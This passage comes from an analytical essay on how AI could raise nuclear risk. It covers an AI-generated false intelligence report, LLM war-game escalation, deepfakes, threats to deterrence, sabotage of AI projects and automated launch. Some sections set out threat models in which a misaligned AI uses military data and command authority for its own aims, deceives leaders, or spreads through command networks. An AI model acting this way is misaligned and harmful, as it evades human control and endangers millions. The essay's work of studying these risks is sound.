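### A false report about a Chinese ship

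The warning system is built to catch errors, but ordinary intelligence reports go through fewer checks. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a false one for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

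The report came from an analyst in Special Operations Command who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered how the analyst had produced the intelligence only when they looked at it more closely, shortly before the operation was due to start.

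One source said the report had "almost started a war". That may be too strong, because China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned replied to CNN. Nobody has established what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Still, the account is detailed, and it is the closest known real case to the first step of the invented crisis.

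The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An analyst reading a chatbot's answer on a screen can see where it came from, but the same claim in an official format looks like the work of an intelligence service, and the next reader has no reason to ask whether software produced it. A rule that a person must approve every action would not have helped much, since several people had presumably approved the operation already. Labeling the claim as AI output and linking it to the original cargo list would have been more useful.

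One of CNN's sources said such errors were not isolated. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common rule for verifying the tools' output.

In another case from the same war, nobody caught the error in time. On 28 February, missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 people. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column, relays a Bloomberg News report that the Pentagon's overreliance on Maven, an AI targeting system, was a major factor, along with outdated intelligence about the site. Planners were trying to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war and had little time to check the list. The US government has not accepted responsibility for the strike, and this account is second-hand, so AI's role remains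 uncertain. If the account is accurate, the planners missed the error largely because they had so little time, whereas officials had time to look again at the ship. A president facing a missile warning would have even less time than the planners did.

### Language models in simulated crises

Commanders may want AI to advise them as well as inform them. In a Politico article relayed by Futurism, an expert described hearing senior commanders ask for a way to use war-game results during a crisis. In the same article, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

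Researchers have had language models play leaders in a crisis to learn what kind of advice the models might give. In the best-known experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

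The players led two fictional nuclear-armed powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The scenarios included a dispute over an alliance, a race for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. They then announced an intended move and chose a real one, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They picked from a list of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. The list described the actions in words, without the numerical scores that Payne used to rank them.

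He also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action. The simulation told the model about the accident but showed its opponent only the action.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use against military forces in the disputed area, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling such as alerts. Payne gives the same percentage for a separate result, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. Both percentages are shares of games, not of the models' decisions.

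The next table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its games.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because an accident replaced a less extreme choice. In one of those turns, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets".

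Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical use. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time pressure. He admits that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

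Payne's results fit earlier work. By his account, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several older models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on the scenario's wording.

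Payne's games had no human players, so his study can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, although the *New York Post* claimed in a headline that it did. The comparison of models with people by Lamparth and colleagues is more relevant, but people in a war game don't face real consequences either and may also behave more aggressively than they would in office.

### Why a game is weak evidence about advice

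The rules of Payne's tournament encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and the scenarios gave players strong reasons not to back down. In some, the instructions told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. One leader was supposed to be unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model that acted boldly in that role was partly following its instructions.

The accidents also favoured escalation. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and that they happened only after a player had reached the nuclear levels. About 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident. Some of the nuclear use that Payne counted may therefore have been a response to accidents. The objection applies less to the lack of concessions, because the models were always free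 to concede.

Advising an official is also a different job from playing one of Payne's games. A real official would ask a model specific questions, such as how China might respond to a blockade, and could ignore the answer. The model would not have to pick one of 30 actions every turn, and nobody would reward it for taking territory. It might give more cautious advice, or it might tell an aggressive official what he wanted to hear. Payne tested neither possibility. He says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he treats the games partly as a way to study crises.

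Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and the models may have identified the scenario as a game. Their training data includes a lot of fiction and Cold War strategy in which people discuss nuclear strikes calmly. A model that repeats this material in a game may also repeat it in a briefing, but researchers would need to test that separately.

The most useful result for anyone who wants AI advice in a crisis is that the advice depends on wording and deadlines. If a small change in the instructions can turn caution into nuclear use, whoever writes the question strongly influences the answer, perhaps without knowing it. An official who wrote "we must act before midnight" might get a more aggressive recommendation than one who left out the deadline, and both might regard the result as neutral analysis.

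### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI to convincingly show something false. Dumbacher argues that deepfakes threaten nuclear security even if people keep full control of the weapons. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another convinced people that President Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. In a more extreme case, she writes, a deepfake might convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy had begun a first strike. An AI system that supports intelligence work might also raise a false alarm about a mobilisation or a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

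Dumbacher is particularly concerned that leaders see such material directly. According to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of her essay, President Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes from their phones. She fears that deceiving a US president for even a few minutes could lead to catastrophe.

A fake video alone would probably not lead a country with good sensors to launch nuclear weapons. Before telling the president that missiles were on their way, American officers would check for heat signatures on satellites and tracks on radar, which a video can't fake. Deepfakes seem more dangerous earlier in a crisis. A false video of a massacre could create public pressure for an attack, or a false mobilisation order could lead the other side to mobilise for real. Satellites would then detect real troop movements,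 and the fake would no longer matter. States with fewer sensors are more exposed because they have less to check a video against.

Deepfakes could also lead people to reject the truth. If a Russian president recorded a message explaining that a missile launch had been an accident, American officials who expected fakes might ignore it. The crisis communications network that many nuclear experts favour would help, because leaders could confirm that they were speaking to each other.

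### Shorter decisions

All of these errors are harder to catch when time is short, and Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for meaningful human judgement. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, gives the example of hypersonic glide weapons in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). These weapons use AI-enabled navigation and control to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so they can get closer to their targets undetected. He estimates that they could cut the time for a decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

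The effect would be smaller for the United States than these figures suggest. A rocket launches the glide weapon, and infrared satellites can detect the rocket's heat as they would for any other missile. A weapon that then flies low would mainly delay confirmation by ground radar and hide where it was heading. The delay still matters because the president might have to decide with one source of evidence instead of two. An American president may already have less than ten minutes to decide.

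Singer adds that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options, which they rejected after days of discussion. If an AI system supplied the first list of options and leaders had no time for a second, they might never learn what it had left out. *The influence of psychological factors in the search for strategic stability* argues more broadly that deterrence has always relied on doubtful assumptions about how rational leaders are, and that AI and hypersonic missiles add time pressure and more chances for misperception.

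Machines can act faster than people can follow, as they did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in share values within minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same day and the exchanges cancelled some of the trades, but nobody could cancel a missile launch.

### Are people worried about the wrong thing?

Singer thinks researchers and officials pay far too much attention to the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons. He expects leaders to keep that decision because they trust their own judgement and would not hand over the most important choice of their lives, and because voters would punish anyone who suggested it. He thinks authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear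 decisions.

He also sees little military need for it. In the war with Iran, AI helped the United States and Israel track thousands of moving targets. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance, so AI has less to find.

Singer thinks the more likely threats are arms racing, misperception and weapons that reduce decision time. The last two overlap heavily with the dangers described here. He mentions deepfakes that have misled heads of state, hallucinations in military software, and leaders who misjudge both their own AI and their enemy's. He agrees with Dumbacher and Thorne on these points more than his title suggests.

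He claims that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. He is probably right, but this is the weak point in his argument, because AI can shape that judgement before a leader knows that a machine was involved. The officials who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship did not have to overrule their own instincts in favour of a chatbot, because they believed they were reading an intelligence report.

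He recommends regulating hypersonic weapons, improving defences and teaching political and military leaders what AI can and can't do, instead of relying on symbolic promises to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Education seems worthwhile because it is cheap and doesn't require a treaty. But even a president who understood automation bias perfectly would depend on officers and analysts for the facts, and would have only a few minutes to ask where those facts came from.

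## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence or provoke a first strike?

A leader with perfectly accurate information might still start a nuclear war if AI made it possible to disarm an enemy, or made the enemy fear that it would soon be disarmed. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, discourages such a war. If Russia destroyed every American missile silo and bomber base tomorrow, American submarines could still destroy Russian cities, so Russia would gain nothing by attacking. Deterrence therefore depends on how many of a country's weapons would survive an attack rather than on the size of its arsenal.

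Nuclear deterrence also limits what a richer or more advanced state can demand. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't impose its will on matters that Russia would risk nuclear war over.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that the winner of a race to build AGI will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds. A country that lost the race might lose proxy wars and influence abroad, but it could still defend its territory. If AGI broke deterrence, the leading country could dictate terms to everyone else, and its rivals would take great risks to prevent that.

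Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects nuclear deterrence to fail. According to Goldstein and Salib, he claims that superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at almost everything) could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right but see no strong reason to assume so, since the weapons are fairly simple machines and many are hidden deep in the ocean. They add that people often underestimate AI but also often imagine that it can do anything.

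### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. To find them, an attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar. Sound can travel far underwater, but the water distorts it and it mixes with the noise of shipping. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint clues. Software could compare sonar recordings, magnetic disturbances from a steel hull, and satellite radar images of the slight wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, would add laser-equipped satellites, which can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow it. He thinks such a network is physically possible but that nobody has built one because of the cost.

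In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies in this debate and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar (sonar that listens without making a sound) can improve submarine detection. Sanchez expects gradual progress and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, disagrees and says the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". Asia Times reports that he thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s. The same article mentions Chinese claims that a surveillance system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, caution that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on each submarine's sound.

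Even 5 per cent might be enough to deter an attack. Suppose that an enemy has ten submarines at sea, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

That leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, and each can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker's odds would be much better if a single breakthrough exposed the whole fleet, because the submarines' chances of survival would no longer be independent. But a single countermeasure could also hide the whole fleet. Winter-Levy says a navy could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

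He also mentions a precedent for submarines being temporarily exposed. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean.

Sanchez's study compares, one by one, the technologies engineers can already describe, so it is a better guide to them than Stupples's forecast. It can't rule out a method nobody has thought of yet, which is what people who expect superintelligence have in mind. But even a sensor based on such a method would have to work across whole oceans, and rivals might notice it during the years it took to build and deploy.

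### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. AI could make the trucks easier to find by searching huge numbers of satellite and drone images almost as they arrive. Pimpale notes that the trucks are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are.

A mobile missile launcher's position goes out of date quickly. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could move up to 30 kilometres during an attacking missile's half-hour flight. The attacker would have to follow every truck continuously, including those in tunnels, or use faster missiles. Pimpale says a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, during which the truck could move only 10 kilometres. Mobile missiles therefore seem more exposed to AI than submarines are, though a country can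 build more trucks and decoys fairly cheaply.

Silos can't move, and enemies already know where they are, so their main protection is launch on warning. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could destroy silos with small warheads and little fallout, killing perhaps tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He fears this would weaken the moral restraint against a first strike.

### Improving missile defence

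An attacker that could shoot down the surviving missiles would not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. In the 1980s the United States spent heavily trying to build a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. It failed, partly because an interceptor cost more than the missile it had to stop, so the other side could respond by building more missiles.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this by automating most of the engineering work. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, but he predicts that military costs will fall only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, which would help the defence but not give it a clear advantage.

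Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. In the accounts of the two rocket companies he uses, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that production includes a lot of office work and overpriced parts, but it also includes welding, materials and launch operations.

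A missile defence also has to stop almost every warhead. Against Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads, a system that stopped 99 per cent would let about 18 through. If a first strike had already destroyed nine-tenths of them, only about two would get through. Missile defence is therefore most threatening when combined with better tracking of the opponent's nuclear weapons. The same arithmetic raises the question of whether small arsenals are easier to destroy.

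The defender could also avoid the interceptors. Russia is developing nuclear-armed underwater drones and nuclear-powered cruise missiles for this purpose, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile in a remote place. This threat is less convincing because a remote place would have no cities to burn.

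### Disabling command systems

An attacker might leave the weapons intact but stop anyone from ordering their use. Goldstein and Salib say that nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not connected to a network, but that an advanced AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. The attacker would have to block every route to every surviving submarine, silo and bomber at once. It could not rehearse this on the real system without risking discovery, and fixing a single software flaw could ruin the plan.

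Pimpale, who is otherwise pessimistic about deterrence, also doubts that AI could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks it might find enough flaws to confuse or delay the defender, which could still tempt an attacker. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a series of war games in which some teams of officers, officials and academics had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those teams launched a nuclear attack.

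A state that feared such an attack could authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons if they can't reach their leaders (predelegation). This would make retaliation more certain, but would also make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

### When fear is enough

An attacker needs to be almost certain of success before it strikes. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. Most would probably have doubts. But China would start worrying about its deterrent if it even suspected that the system worked.

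*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that states could feel pressure to strike first if AI-based tracking undermined their confidence in their submarines and mobile missiles. Pimpale expects states that merely believe in the threat to build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning and allow less time for decisions. They might do this years before a rival could disarm them, or even if no rival ever could.

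An all-out attack by the frightened state would rarely make sense, though, because the other side could still retaliate. Let *W* be the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, *S* the harm from domination by its rival, and *q* the chance that waiting leads to domination. Attacking early is worthwhile only if

*W* < *q* × *S*

If nuclear war would be worse than domination, this is never true, however likely domination is.

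A smaller attack is more tempting. Suppose that nuclear war would cause harm *W* and domination by a rival would cause half as much. Suppose also that bombing the rival's data centres would cut the chance of domination from 50 to 10 per cent but carry a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. The bombing would avoid an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.5*W* = 0.2*W* and add one of 0.1*W*. A leader who believed these invented numbers might order it, even if neither side wanted a nuclear war.

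There is some historical reason to expect restraint. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither. But its leaders did not expect China to be able to disarm them within a few years, and some people now fear that AI could enable a rival to do that.

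### Broken promises and secret progress

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that very fast AI progress would make war more likely, even between rational states. He has in mind a period when AI automates scientific research, so military technology changes much faster than it does today.

He starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon examined, which is why states fight when war is so wasteful that there should usually be some bargain both sides would prefer. One reason is that they can't trust each other to keep the bargain. If a country is about to build a decisive weapon, its rival could offer it money in return for a promise never to use it, but nobody could enforce that promise once the weapon existed. Today states keep many promises because others can punish them for cheating. A country far enough ahead in AI might no longer fear punishment,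 and a rival that foresaw this might attack while it still could.

States also keep secrets about their strength and have reasons to lie about it. Faster research would give them more to hide. A country with a new weapon might want to demonstrate it to win a concession, but a demonstration would help the other side develop a defence. If the country kept the weapon secret, both sides might expect to win a war and refuse to back down.

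The argument about promises is stronger than the one about secrecy, because an unenforceable promise is a problem even if both sides know everything. Secrecy can prevent a war as well as cause one, since a state that doesn't know it is falling behind has no reason to attack early.

Cotton-Barratt can't say how much the risk would rise. As a first guess, one might think AI is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. The average risk would still be about five times today's, since the average of 0.1 and 10 is 5.05. He is unsure whether misaligned AI, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the greatest danger from rapid AI progress.

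His main remedy is for states to agree early on how to share the power that AI brings, as well as its profits, so that each has a better option than war. He also hopes AI could act as an arms inspector that both sides trust, but he expects the danger to come before such tools are ready. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, but a temporary pause might increase the danger if some states kept working in secret or if progress was faster afterwards.

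### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can avoid this race by threatening each other's AI projects instead of each other's cities. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker would be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each country would be deterred from building an AI that would let it dominate the others, because its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished.

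The threatened attacks get more severe in steps:

1. Spies steal information about the project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of the model.
3. Open cyberattacks damage data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. States threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because a large data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or insiders might still get in. To keep the standoff from turning into war, they want rivals to explain in advance what they would attack and why. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals don't bomb a company that only runs chatbots.

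The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. In a general discussion of how a lagging state might respond, Pimpale thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably lead to war. He adds that milder sabotage works only early on, because once the gap is large enough the leading country has already trained its dangerous systems. A state that took MAIM seriously would therefore have to act before it knew whether a project was a real threat. Nuclear retaliation doesn't have this problem, because it comes after an attack.

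Secret sabotage also conflicts with deterrence, because a country that blames its own engineers for a failed training run will not learn to fear its rival and will probably try again. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in attacks that look like ordinary software faults, since they are less likely to provoke a crisis. Open attacks make the threat clear but are more dangerous.

MAIM plausibly describes what frightened governments might do. It is much less certain that they would stop at damaging computers, especially if the victim had nuclear weapons and thought its rival was trying to dominate it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely, and they hope states will use the time to agree on ways to check each other's projects.

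### Perimeter and the case for an American version

A state that fears losing its leaders or communications in a first strike could automate part of its retaliation. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone switched it on, the system was supposed to monitor radiation, ground shaking and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not reach the leadership, it would give launch authority to a more junior officer in a protected bunker.

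In most accounts of Perimeter, a person made the final decision. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, experts disagree about exactly how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. It did not use AI in the modern sense. Because it waited for signs of an explosion, it was less vulnerable to false alarms than launch on warning.

In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz report, they argued that the United States may need one because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond. Such a system might convince an enemy that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

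But American submarines don't have to fire within minutes, because they would probably survive the attack. The United States mainly needs someone who can give them an order afterwards, and a protected line of succession could ensure that without giving the decision to a machine. Automation would also introduce new faults. In a system Goldstein and Salib imagine, which launches unless officials regularly send it a coded message, a broken transmitter could start a nuclear war.

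### Would an automated threat work?

Automation could also help a state that wants to attack. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a standoff to two mountaineers tied together. One of them can't credibly threaten to jump, but can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where both might slip. Giving the launch decision to a computer that doesn't take the consequences into account might frighten an opponent in a similar way.

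Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. They questioned 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

Everyone read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This first version did not mention a nuclear response. In a second version, Putin explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. The threat was either that he would order the launch himself or that an AI system would launch automatically. The researchers randomly assigned each member of the public to read one of these two threats. There were few MPs, so each read both, in random order.

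In the first survey, respondents put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher when the launch was automated than when Putin would decide. They also put the risk of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. When the launch was automated, 20 per cent strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide.

The second survey removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz's later article says automation increased belief in the threat by over 13 points, a figure that apparently comes from this larger survey.

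The MPs' average answers were as follows.

| | Vague warning | Putin decides | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to NATO action, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one Putin controlled, or significantly more likely to cause an accident. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it (roughly ten of the 117 MPs). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

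Most of the effect came from making the threat explicit. On the 7-point scale, opposition among MPs rose by 0.39 points when Putin made an explicit threat but kept control over carrying it out, and by another 0.18 when he automated it. A government that wanted to frighten NATO could therefore get much of the benefit without giving up control.

Participants in the experiment were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Proving this would be the hardest problem for a real government making the threat, because it would not want to show its enemies the software and would have good reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think a bluff might still work if the other side considered it reasonably likely to be true. They recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, because governments that fear a disarming attack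 have the most reason to automate. They also support a treaty against automated launch, but admit that compliance might be impossible to verify.

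## Could an AI system, or someone using one, cause a nuclear launch?

The automated launch system in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey would carry out its own government's threat. An AI system, or a person using one, might also cause nuclear use that the weapons' owners never intended. A state could give an AI system launch functions that the system then misuses. A system or its user could deceive the officials who decide whether to launch, or break into the networks that carry their orders. AI could also help a new state or a terrorist group build a nuclear weapon. Each route faces different barriers, and experts trust some of them much more than others.

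### A system with launch functions

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command: maintaining and deploying forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and "force direction", which means carrying out decisions to fire, stop or disable weapons. An AI system that only plans or monitors can mislead people, but to launch a weapon itself, it would need a part in making decisions or carrying them out.

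No public evidence shows that any state has given modern AI such a role. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, but the work he described was analysing large streams of data (quoted in Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, think nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, War on the Rocks, 2026).

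If a state did give an AI system launch authority, some of the usual barriers would stop working. Launch crews use authentication codes to check that an order came from an authorised sender, but the codes can't show whether the sender had a good reason for it, so a misaligned system with the authority to send orders would pass the check. American missile crews would still have to turn their keys, but they train to obey authentic orders. States that store their warheads apart from their missiles would be somewhat safer, because people would have to fit the warheads first. The most important barrier to this kind of launch is a government's decision to keep launch authority for itself.

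Many experts trust that barrier, at least in the strongest states. Singer adds a technical reason in AI Frontiers, which is that a launch system would have to withstand manipulated data from enemies, and engineers have found this very hard to achieve. He also notes that China's rules let only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who leads the Communist Party, order a nuclear launch. Vaddi and McGuire say on ChinaTalk that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

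*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet Union's Dead Hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and says the idea might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. It also acknowledges that an AI system might decide more rationally than a person. But that would help only if the system had the aims its makers intended, and better reasoning would make a misaligned system more dangerous.

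An AI system might benefit from a military role even without launch authority. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a misaligned system could use military data to understand its situation more accurately. The power to issue commands would help it pursue its aims, and more autonomy would leave people fewer chances to intervene. The paper adds that some roles could improve safety, such as auditing another AI system's decisions after something has gone wrong. That kind of auditor would need to read a lot of data but would not need the power to issue commands.

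### Deceiving the people who decide

Someone trying to deceive a president can choose lies that fit what the president already believes, whereas a software error is convincing only by chance. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes "soft" from "hard" deception, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Soft deception uses messages about an adversary or its politics to persuade leaders that a nuclear strike is necessary, while hard deception uses manipulated technical data or signals.

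The American warning system is better protected against hard deception, because a false satellite reading would need a matching radar track. But soft deception can bypass the sensors.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Several feared that the president's sources of information had become a target. An enemy might combine false reports, fake messages from trusted people and attacks on sensors to provoke a mistaken retaliation. It could also use them to convince the president that a real attack was a false alarm or that parts of the American force were disloyal.

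The second purpose makes more sense for an enemy state, since few governments would want to trick a rival into firing missiles at them. But a third party, such as a terrorist group or a smaller state, might try to make two nuclear powers fight each other, which Cold War strategists called catalytic war.

Junior staff are another possible target. Armed forces try to screen out people with poor judgement, doubtful loyalty or secrets that expose them to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues object that this screening treats each person's weaknesses as fixed, when an enemy can now make them worse. The enemy could use phone and app data to help identify people who work with nuclear weapons, then use AI to send each of them tailored messages for months. The interviewers contrast today's officers with one who served at a Montana air force station in 1969. He usually had less than $10 in his wallet and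 placed one catalogue order a year, so a foreign spy had very little to study.

Two-person rules help against manipulation because one compromised officer can't act alone. A campaign aimed at hundreds of officers is more likely to compromise both members of a crew, but an American missile crew would still lack the unlocking codes that arrive with a real order. Manipulating junior staff therefore looks like a better way to delay a launch than to cause one, since causing one would require persuading the president.

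### Breaking into command networks

An intruder who wanted to cause a launch would have to reach the right network, forge an order with valid codes, and get crews to act on it. The first barrier is an "air gap", which means that the network has no connection to any outside network, so an attacker can't reach it over the internet.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where thirty specialists discussed these barriers. Some feared that autonomous AI agents could take over the command system, and proposed air gaps and certain hardware designs to stop agents from spreading. Participants also pointed out that much of the American system is too old to support AI in its operations. This slows down useful AI as well as harmful AI, and the obstacle will shrink as the Pentagon modernises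 the system.

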